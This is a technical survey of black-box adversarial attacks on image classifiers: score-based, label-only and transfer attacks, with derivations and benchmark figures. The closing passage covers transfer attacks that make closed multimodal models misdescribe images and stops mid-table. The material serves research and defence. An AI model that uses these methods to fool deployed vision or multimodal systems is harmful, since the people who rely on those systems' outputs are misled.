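### Score-based attacks inside a diffusion model

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) adapted six score-based attacks to alter a diffusion model's compressed representation of a photograph instead of its pixels. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise from such a representation in many small steps. The researchers converted each photograph into a partly noisy representation and let the model restore it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attack used the classifier's scores on the decoded picture to alter the representation slightly.

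The table sets the new results beside older results for attacks on pixels. The older figures are for ResNet-50 with at most 10,000 queries. The new figures are the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers, which was 89.4% before the attack. ZOsignSGD resembles NES but compares each test point with the current image rather than an opposite point.

| Attack | Pixels, 2018–2019: average queries (failures) | Diffusion, 2026: accuracy left after 360 queries | After 720 queries |
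|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | not tested | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 1,397 (10.4%) | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 129 (0.1%) | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 727 (1.4%) | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 73 (0.0%) | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 582 (12.7%), under ℓ2 | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Square Attack was the best on pixels but came fifth here. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that changing the whole representation in every query worked better than changing a small part of it. Square Attack may also lose its advantage because its patches no longer line up with the filters that process the pixels. ZOsignSGD may lead NES because it needs about one query per direction instead of two.

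The new attacks put no limit on the change to any pixel, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The researchers instead used FID, a statistical measure of how far a set of images departs from real photographs, to check that the pictures still looked natural. The best attack's pictures scored 59.6, close to the unaltered photographs' 57.8. The strongest surrogate-based method they tested reduced accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

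ZOsignSGD reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries. Chen, Cheng and colleagues also compared attacks using scores and labels on ResNet-50. ZOsignSGD, which used scores, reduced accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries. A label-only attack in the same diffusion model reduced it to 39.4% with 720 queries and 45.2% with 7,200. The additional queries brought the label-only attack's images closer to the originals, but also so close to the boundary that many returned to their original class when saved as ordinary 8-bit images.

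## What can an attacker learn from labels alone?

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing about the slope of the margin until a query lands close to the decision boundary. In the two-class example, the points (3, 1), (3.1, 1) and (3, 1.1) have margins of 8, 8.3 and 8.4, but all three get the label A, as does every other point within 1.6 of (3, 1). An attacker who tests small changes there learns only that the boundary is further away.

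On the boundary, small changes do affect the label. At (3, −1), where the margin is zero, a step of 0.1 to the right raises the margin to 0.3 and gives the label A, while a step of 0.1 to the left lowers it to −0.3 and gives B. A step of (0.1, −0.1) changes the margin by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which also gives B. The label after a short step from the boundary therefore shows the sign of the slope in that direction. Each query gives one such bit, and label-only attacks combine them.

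### Getting to the boundary

The attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels differently from the original, even if the two look nothing alike. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and any photograph of the target class works for a targeted one. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between this input and the original. Binary search finds the place by querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeating.

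Suppose the attacker starts from (3, 1) and knows that (0, 0) has the label B. The midpoint (1.5, 0.5) gets the label A, so the boundary lies between it and (0, 0). The next midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), gets the label B. Ten queries locate the boundary on this line to within a thousandth of the starting interval, and 20 to within a millionth. The search ends at about (1.15, 0.38), which is 1.95 away from (3, 1), while the shortest distance to the boundary is 1.6.

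For images, the first boundary point is much worse. If the line towards the noise behaves like a random direction, then by the √d law it crosses the boundary at about 55 times the shortest distance for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 times for a 224-by-224 photograph. The attacker spends the rest of the attack searching along the boundary for a closer point.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks. Their Boundary Attack starts from a wrongly labelled picture. It takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack continues from the new picture. Otherwise, it goes back and tries another random direction.

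The attack adjusts the lengths of both steps. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the steps towards the original when too many of them fail. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original are close to zero in length.

The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as short as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. The second comparison probably overstates the Boundary Attack's advantage, because Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings. It did worse than DeepFool in their tests, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse on ImageNet. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary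 Attack ten times on one image, it ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar length.

The attack needed many queries because it had so little information. On ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million forward passes to converge, compared with 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. Far fewer queries were enough to produce a perturbation that people could hardly see. In a targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture looked to people like only a cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

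The Boundary Attack needs many queries largely because it makes no further use of what a failed step reveals, which is that the step's direction leads back towards the correct label.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, uses the failed steps as well as the successful ones. Each round has four parts:

1. Binary search finds a point x on the boundary, on the line between the original and the current wrongly labelled image.
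2. The attack queries B points around x and estimates the normal vector from their labels.
3. It moves from x along the estimate, further into the region with the wrong label. In round t, the first step it tries is D/√t long, where D is the distance from x to the original. If the label there is correct, it halves the step until the label is wrong.
4. Binary search between this new point and the original then starts the next round.

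The estimate in the second part is

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length one, δ is a short distance, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. A direction that leads to a wrong label goes into the sum as it is, and a direction that leads to a correct label goes in reversed. Every term therefore points at least slightly towards the wrong-label region.

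At (3, −1) in the two-class example, short steps along (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the correct label A. The attack reverses both steps and adds them to get (−1, −1), which is only 8 degrees from the true direction into B's region, (−3, −4). Scores would have given the exact direction by showing slopes of 3 and 4. The labels show that both slopes are positive but not that one is larger.

### How good is an estimate from bits?

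Let n be the unit normal vector to the boundary, pointing towards the wrong label. If the boundary is flat, φ is the sign of ⟨n,u⟩, so each term φu contributes |⟨n,u⟩| along n. For a random direction u, ⟨n,u⟩ has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its average size is √(2/(πd)). The B terms together therefore contribute B√(2/(πd)) along n on average.

The terms also have parts at right angles to n. These point in unrelated directions, so the whole sum has a length of only about √B, as long as B is much smaller than d. Dividing the part along n by this length gives the cosine between the estimate and the normal vector:

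√(2B/πd).

With 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the cosine is 0.14 and the estimate is about 82 degrees off. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived the exact average for directions at right angles to one another,

√B · Γ(d/2) / (Γ((d+1)/2) · √π),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This also gives 0.144. Their formula for the average squared cosine implies a standard deviation of only 0.011, so the quality of the estimate hardly depends on luck.

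With scores, the cosine would be √(B/d), so losing the sizes of the slopes reduces the alignment by about a fifth, as it does for SimBA. The label-only attacker can compensate by using π/2 (about 1.57) times as many directions. Since NES uses two queries per direction, a label-only attacker who is already on the boundary can match 200 NES queries with 157. Scores regain their advantage as B approaches d, because exact slopes along d perpendicular directions determine the whole gradient, while the signs of those slopes give an average cosine of only 0.80.

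The bits are useful because an attacker can combine them. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker would have to draw nearly 50 million random directions for an even chance that one of them has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal vector. Adding up 48 random directions with the right signs gives the same cosine.

Chen and colleagues describe the 2018 label-only attack on Inception v3 as building substitute scores from labels and running projected gradient descent on those scores, rather than collecting bits as described above. The high number of queries it used, 2.7 million, therefore reflects this method as well as how little information a label carries.

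### Why such a rough direction is enough

An estimate that is 82 degrees off can still make the perturbation much shorter, because the binary search back towards the original removes most of the error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at a distance r from a flat boundary, and the first boundary point is 55r away. A step of 55r along an estimate from 100 directions goes 7.9r beyond the boundary and nearly 55r sideways, so the new point is about 77r to the side of the original. The straight line from the original to the new point crosses the boundary 1/(1 + 7.9), or 11%, of the way along, where the sideways error is only 8.7r, compared with about 55r at the first boundary point.

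The first round reduces the distance from 55r to 8.7r. By default, HopSkipJump uses 100√t directions in round t, so later estimates are better. The distance falls to 5.2r after the second round and 2.7r after the fifth, by which point the attack has used about 950 queries, roughly 110 of them for binary search. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the estimate from 100 directions has a cosine of only 0.02, and the first round reduces the distance from 388r to about 61r.

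Real boundaries curve, which limits how large δ can be. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the estimate's average and the gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / 8G²,

where G is the length of the gradient on the boundary and L limits how fast the gradient changes nearby. They therefore make δ proportional to 1/d. But δ can't be too small either, because binary search stops slightly short of the boundary. If the test steps are shorter than the remaining gap, all of them get the same label and the attacker learns nothing. Under the ℓ2 measure, the attack sets δ to D/d and searches until the gap is at most about D/d^1.5, which takes 18 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. A random step of length D/d typically moves D/d^1.5 along the normal vector, just enough to cross such a gap.

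Even so, more test points tend to land on one side than the other. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average φ from each φ before it adds up the directions.

When D is 0.56, a test step changes a typical CIFAR-10 pixel by only about a thousandth of one brightness level in an 8-bit file. The default settings therefore suit a model that accepts unrounded numbers. An attacker targeting a service that accepts only ordinary image files would need longer test steps and would have to tolerate more error from curvature.

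Chen and colleagues also prove that the attack converges, but only when there are two classes and the attacker has the exact gradient. It converges to a point where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary, which need not be the closest boundary point to the original. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink slightly faster than the D/√t used in the actual attack.

### How many queries it takes

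Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT, which the next part explains. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network is a 20-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
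| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Its median perturbation at 1,000 queries was 4.3 times its median at 20,000, a larger ratio than the 2.7 from the flat-boundary calculation. In ℓ∞ distance, about 70% of its CIFAR-10 perturbations were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries, a rate the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000.

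With enough queries, attacks that use only labels can approach the results of white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which is white-box, produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 0.33, and targeted HopSkipJump reached a comparable size with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the white-box average was 0.96, and untargeted HopSkipJump came close with 10,000 to 15,000 queries. That comparison is uneven because the white-box attack was targeted, which is harder. Targeted HopSkipJump was still far behind after 25,000 queries, and it may have become stuck because it started from an arbitrary photograph of the target class.

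Gradient masking does not stop label-only attacks, because they never use the gradient of the scores. Defensive distillation, for example, masks gradients by pushing a network's probabilities very close to 0 and 1. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, FGSM failed completely against distilled networks. The Boundary Attack still worked, though its perturbations were 8% longer than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

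Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient. They also turned every pixel black or white before classification. With the cut-off at a brightness of 0.1, about 96% of the digits had an adversarial example within an ℓ2 size of 3 after 1,000 queries. Moving the cut-off to 0.5 made the model harder to attack, and the median perturbation reached a size of 3 after 3,000 queries.

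Moving the boundary further from the inputs helps a defender. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of digits with 50,000 queries at the same ℓ∞ limit. An iterated white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%, so HopSkipJump was probably not limited by its lack of access to the weights.

### Distance as a function of direction

Other attackers search for the direction θ from the original image that minimizes g(θ), the distance at which the label first changes. In the two-class example, g from (3, 1) is 2 straight down, 2.67 straight left and 1.6 along (−3, −4). It is infinite along (4, −3), which is parallel to the boundary.

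An attacker who sees only labels can use binary search to find g, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. g usually changes smoothly with direction even though the label does not, so an attack called OPT estimates the slopes of g by finite differences, much as a score-based attack does with the margin. Each value of g requires a full binary search, so the estimate takes many queries.

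*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaced these searches with single queries. To test whether a new direction is better, the attacker moves the current distance g(θ) along it and checks the label. If the label is already wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Suppose the attacker in the example starts with the direction straight down, where g is 2, and tilts it slightly to the left. Moving 2 units along (−0.1, −1) leads to about (2.80, −0.99), which has the label B, so the tilt is an improvement. The attack then adds up random tilts, typically 200 at a time, each with the sign it has learned for that tilt. Sign-OPT needed a fifth to a tenth as many queries as the best earlier attacks.

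These test points all lie close to one point on the boundary, so Sign-OPT collects nearly the same bits as HopSkipJump. Ma and colleagues proved the cosine formula for Sign-OPT's estimate of the slopes of g.

Ma and colleagues also studied what happens when the attacker adds a direction from a surrogate model. Suppose this direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient of g, and the attacker combines it with 99 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker gives every direction equal weight and chooses only its sign, their formula gives the sum an average cosine of 0.17 with the gradient, well below the 0.5 of the surrogate's direction alone. With ideal weights, the cosine would be 0.52. Their remedy, Prior-OPT, uses a few more queries on binary searches to measure how useful the surrogate's direction is, and weights it accordingly. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,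 their approach was more query-efficient than 11 other attacks.

RayS, an untargeted ℓ∞ attack, searches only directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down, instead of estimating slopes. It uses these directions because strong ℓ∞ perturbations often have this form. It starts with all the changes upwards, reverses them one large block at a time, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer. It then repeats this with smaller blocks. *ADBA* (2024) reduced the number of binary searches by comparing two candidate reversals at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label there, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the attacker does not need to measure the exact distance to the boundary in either. If both do, the attack shortens the distance until their results differ or it reaches a limit on the number of comparisons.

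### Using the shape of the boundary

Several attacks use geometry to make more progress from each boundary point. *CGBA* (2023) estimates the normal vector as HopSkipJump does, but searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the estimated normal vector. Its diameter joins the two points, so every other point on the curve is closer to the original than the current boundary point is. One end has the correct label and the other is on the boundary, next to the region with the wrong label, so binary search along the curve can find a crossing even where the boundary bends sharply.

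If the boundary is flat and the normal vector is exact, a single search finds the closest point. In the two-class example, if the original is (3, 1) and the current boundary point is (3, −1), the semicircle has its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 1. It meets the boundary line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 at (2.04, −0.28), which is the closest boundary point to the original, at a distance of 1.6. The search works because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, so the line from the original to the crossing point is perpendicular to the boundary.

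TtBA also estimates the normal vector but mixes it with the current perturbation's direction, and it measures curvature to detect when the search is stuck. SurFree and the *Triangle Attack* (2021) don't estimate the normal vector. The Triangle Attack picks a random plane through the original image and the current adversarial example. It then looks for a third point in that plane that forms a triangle with them, is closer to the original and still has the wrong label. Like SurFree, it restricts its changes mainly to low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image, so it has fewer directions to try.

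### Label-only attacks in 2026

The label-only attacks of 2026 still get one bit from each query. They save queries by choosing a better starting direction or by searching among fewer directions, both of which rely on general knowledge about images.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improves on the starting directions of RayS and ADBA. Without querying the classifier, DPAttack divides the photograph into small blocks, measures how strongly each frequency varies from block to block, and creates noise with the same mixture of frequencies. On ResNet-50, this noise reached the boundary at an average ℓ∞ size of 0.078, compared with 0.315 for uniform random noise. DPAttack then reverses the sign of the noise across whole runs of same-sign pixels, instead of fixed blocks. For a 224-by-224 photograph,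 this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 runs to search, instead of 150,528 individual pixel values.

The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack succeeded against ResNet-50, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

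With a limit of 5,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded on every photograph. The median number of queries needed was 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of the photographs within ten queries. DPAttack's advantage over ADBA was much smaller against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of photographs with 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%.

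Liu and colleagues attribute the good start to a match between the frequencies that vary most in photographs and the frequencies networks are most sensitive to. The evidence is mixed. On a vision transformer, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the three colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was only 0.03 for brightness, the channel that matters most to the networks, although the starting directions worked well there too.

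Their figures for HopSkipJump are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They report success on only 21% of photographs after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.017 after as many queries, also on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so well over half of the perturbations were within 0.05. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is therefore more informative than the one with HopSkipJump.

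*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) moves CGBA's semicircular search into an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from that list. The attack estimates the normal vector and searches for the boundary in the compressed space. This space has fewer dimensions, so by the cosine formula the same number of bits gives a better estimate. Rebuilt images are slightly blurred, so the attack rebuilds both the original and the altered version and adds only the difference between them to the real photograph.

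On ResNet-50, the untargeted attack reached a median ℓ2 perturbation size of 2.5 with 2,500 queries. In the same tests, HopSkipJump was still at 3.4 after 10,000, which suggests that the new attack needs less than a quarter as many queries. The saving looks smaller against the original HopSkipJump results, which Chen and colleagues measured on other photographs. Their medians were 9.75 at 1,000 queries and 2.30 at 5,000, compared with 4.5 and 2.0 for the new attack. The compressed search therefore seems to help most at the start.

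Using the autoencoder can even lead to longer perturbations later in the attack. After 10,000 queries against a vision transformer, the average perturbation length was 1.7 for ordinary CGBA and 3.1 for the new attack. CGBA's median was also lower on VGG16, at 1.4 compared with 2.5. This is probably because the autoencoder cannot produce some of the fine pixel patterns that make up the shortest perturbations. Khine and colleagues accept the longer perturbations because the resulting images score better on measures of visual similarity.

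A targeted attack must also find a direction that leads to the target class. In *GuidedRay* (September 2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues measured how rare such directions are. Starting from an ImageNet photograph, they followed the direction given by the signs of its pixel differences from a second photograph, and checked whether the label ever became a randomly chosen target. It did so 0.5% of the time when the second photograph came from some other class, and 10.1% when it came from the target class.

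GuidedRay starts from a photograph of the target class and makes many varied copies by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. Each copy gives a direction, and a single query tests whether the target label appears at one point along it. The attack rejects a direction that fails this test, even though it might have worked at another distance. It runs a binary search only along the first direction that passes, then refines that direction as RayS does.

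GuidedRay needed 640 queries to succeed on 20% of images from CIFAR-10, compared with 1,329 for the fastest other attack. It needed 641 instead of 1,557 on ImageNet and 2,628 instead of 3,990 on CIFAR-100, so it used 34% to 59% fewer queries across the three datasets. The ImageNet tests allowed a generous ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels out of 255, while the limit for the other two datasets was 0.03.

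More photographs of the target class helped more than additional queries. With one photograph, GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6% of ImageNet images after 1,000 queries and 40.2% after 5,000. With 30, it succeeded on 50.9% after 1,000 queries and 77.4% after 5,000. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Yuan and colleagues achieved a 5.7% success rate with one photograph and 5,000 queries, while none of the other attacks they tested exceeded 1.3%.

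## Can an attack succeed without access to the target model?

An attacker who cannot query a model can still fool it, usually by making an adversarial example on a different model and hoping that it transfers. Suppose the attacker in the two-class example knows nothing about the target but has a surrogate model. The target's margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the surrogate's is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5. At (3, 1) the surrogate's margin is 10 and its gradient is (4, 3). The shortest perturbation to the surrogate's boundary is (−1.6, −1.2), which leads to (1.4, −0.2). The target's margin there is −1.6, so the target gives the label B. The attack works because the target's boundary runs close to the surrogate's. The two gradients are 16 degrees apart, and the attacker moves 2 units where 1.6 would have been enough.

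### Early surrogate attacks

Biggio and colleagues had already fooled a malware detector through a surrogate in 2013. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did the same to a digit classifier that they could reach only over the internet and that returned only labels. They had the target label a small set of digits and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then made a new input from each old one,

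x′ = x + λ · sign(∇s(x)),

where s is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a small step. The target labelled the new inputs, and the surrogate's training started again on the larger set. These steps follow the directions in which the surrogate is most sensitive, so the queries tend to go where they reveal most about the boundary.

After 6,400 queries, the surrogate classified only about 81% of test digits correctly, but the target mislabelled 84% of the FGSM examples made with it. Amazon's service mislabelled 96% of the examples made with a simpler surrogate, and Google's mislabelled 89%, after 800 queries each. The perturbations changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was easy to see. The attackers queried the target only to train the surrogate, and could then attack any number of new digits without further queries. They needed only a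 rough copy of the target, which is easier to make than an exact one.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Yanpei Liu and colleagues (2016) attacked networks without querying them. They made adversarial examples on one of five ImageNet networks and tested them on the other four. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another network. When the researchers made targeted examples using four networks at once, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they held out. A direction that crosses the boundaries of four networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one boundary. The perturbations were again large, with a typical change of about 30 brightness levels out of 255.

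They also tested Clarifai's image-tagging service without knowing its network or training data. It gave a label close to the intended one for 18% of the targeted examples made using several networks, and for 2% of those made using one network.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Starting from a test input, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, towards an input of another class, or in a random direction, and recorded where each model changed its label. On average, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, so a perturbation that goes a little beyond one boundary will often cross the other. On MNIST, they found about 25 perpendicular directions in which a perturbation could fool two networks at once.

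They also built a case where transfer fails by adding to MNIST digits a pattern that a quadratic classifier can use but a linear one cannot. Both classifiers were accurate and easy to fool, but adversarial examples made on one did not work on the other. Two models can therefore solve the same task with very different boundaries near a given input.

### Why separately trained models share mistakes

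In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) count at least ten theories of transfer with experimental support. Three concern the boundary directly: that models trained on the same task have similar boundaries, that their gradients point in similar directions, and that they rely on the same image features. The first two are closely related, because boundaries that run parallel near a photograph have the same normal vector there.

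In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's gradient is more closely aligned with the target's. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Yanpei Liu and colleagues that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other, even though untargeted attacks transferred well.

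The size of ε probably explains this, because a large perturbation, as in the tests by Lord and colleagues, can cross the boundary even in a poorly aligned direction. For Inception v3, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 allows a perturbation 100 times as long as the average one Carlini and Wagner found on ImageNet. If the boundary is flat and at that average distance, a perturbation of this length can cross it with a cosine of just 0.01 to the normal vector. That is still about five times the typical value for a random direction, and random noise would reach it about once in six million tries. Two gradients can therefore look unrelated and still be aligned enough for an attack to transfer. With ε at 4/255, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.04.

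Shared features would explain why the boundaries are similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored the image under that label. Nearly all of these labels would have looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images and labels still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must have contained faint patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images, so any network trained for accuracy is likely to learn many of the same patterns.

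*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested what two networks share when an attack transfers between them. A network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H internal numbers. In the paper's simplified model, the score is w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. If a second network has the same representation rotated by a random amount, and its weights are rotated to match, it gives every input the same score as the first. The two networks therefore have identical boundaries, and any perturbation of the input has the same effect on both.

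A perturbation added directly to the internal numbers behaves differently. If the attacker finds the best one for the first network and adds it to the second, its effect shrinks by a factor of cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. The average size of this factor is about

√(2/πH),

which is the same formula as for the alignment of a random direction with the normal vector. With 512 internal numbers it is 3.5%, and half the time the change pushes the score the wrong way.

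The experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked networks but rarely on others, though some made at the first layer did transfer. This supports the view that an attacker uses another model to learn where the target's decision boundary lies in image space, not how the target works internally. However, the proof assumes identical boundaries, so it cannot explain why separately trained networks would have similar ones. The experiment also used ℓ∞ limits of 0.25 to 1.0, far above the usual 8/255 (0.03) for CIFAR-10.

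### Choosing a surrogate

How much an attacker can learn from a surrogate depends on what it has in common with the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. They used each detector to alter 2,000 manipulated images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

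They used AutoAttack without its DLR part, which needs at least three classes, and a Carlini–Wagner-style attack that averages its gradient over small rotations, shifts, changes of size and noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were made for. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and the Carlini–Wagner version 19.5%. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when surrogate and target shared one property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

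| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of deepfakes used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These differences are all statistically significant, and they fit the idea that models with more similar designs and training data have more similar boundaries. But the two attacks rank the factors differently, so no single measure of similarity between models can determine whether attacks will transfer. An attack that must survive small rotations and noise may have to use patterns that come from the data, while AutoAttack can exploit details of one network design. This explanation is a guess, because Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or boundaries. They also trained each detector only once.

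Low average success rates can hide a vulnerable target. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if either attack worked with any surrogate, excluding surrogates that had the target's design or its complete set of training deepfakes. By this count, the average success rate was 64.5%. This is an upper bound for an attacker without access, who would need the target's answers to know which version of an image works. Each image had 60 to 80 versions, depending on the target, so an attacker able to send that many label queries could try them all without estimating the normal vector.

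Adversarial training changes which surrogates are useful. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples on four small ImageNet networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of every network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on these examples, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
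|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced some of the networks. An adversarially trained network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded more to feather texture and background. They argue that different networks are more likely to share features such as the head, body and legs, so perturbations aimed at those features transfer better. The figures in one row are harder to compare with each other because adversarial training had already reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to between 50% and 72%.

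Djilani and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary targets. Their attacks' success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 was on average 35 percentage points lower with a strongly robust surrogate than with an ordinary one. Against robust targets, the robust surrogate raised the success rate by about 6 points. The success rate of one attack, Ghost, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a robust transformer. The gradients of robust targets were also more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones.

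Two differences between the studies could explain this. Awad and colleagues attacked with ε at 16/255 and used surrogates hardened only against changes of 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues attacked at 4/255 and used much more robust surrogates. A robust network's gradient points towards changes in visible features, such as the shape of a head, and these changes are probably too large to fit within 4/255. An ordinary surrogate's gradient points towards faint patterns that work within that limit if the target responds to them too.

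Most robust targets resist transfer attacks in either case. With perturbations limited to 4/255, one of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary network and about 2% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020.

### Transfer to closed multimodal models

Since 2025, much of the work on transfer has concerned multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The companies that make them don't disclose the weights, and usually don't disclose how the image-processing component works. These models have no fixed list of labels, so an attack succeeds if the model describes the altered image as something else. Whoever scores the description in effect decides where the boundary is.

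The attacker starts with a source picture x and a target picture z whose content the model is supposed to report. Open models such as CLIP convert each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The attacker changes x until its numbers resemble those of z, by solving

maximise Σ cos(f_m(x + δ), f_m(z)), with no pixel of δ above ε,

where f_m is the mth surrogate and cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The attack then goes to the closed model without any queries during its construction.

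In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogates and 300 steps, with ε at 16/255. Their attack matches both whole pictures and groups of small patches, giving less weight to patches that have no good counterpart. It varies the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation does not depend on one setting. The table gives the results for 1,000 pairs of pictures on five models, next to those of MPCAttack, an attack from earlier in 2026.

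| Target | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
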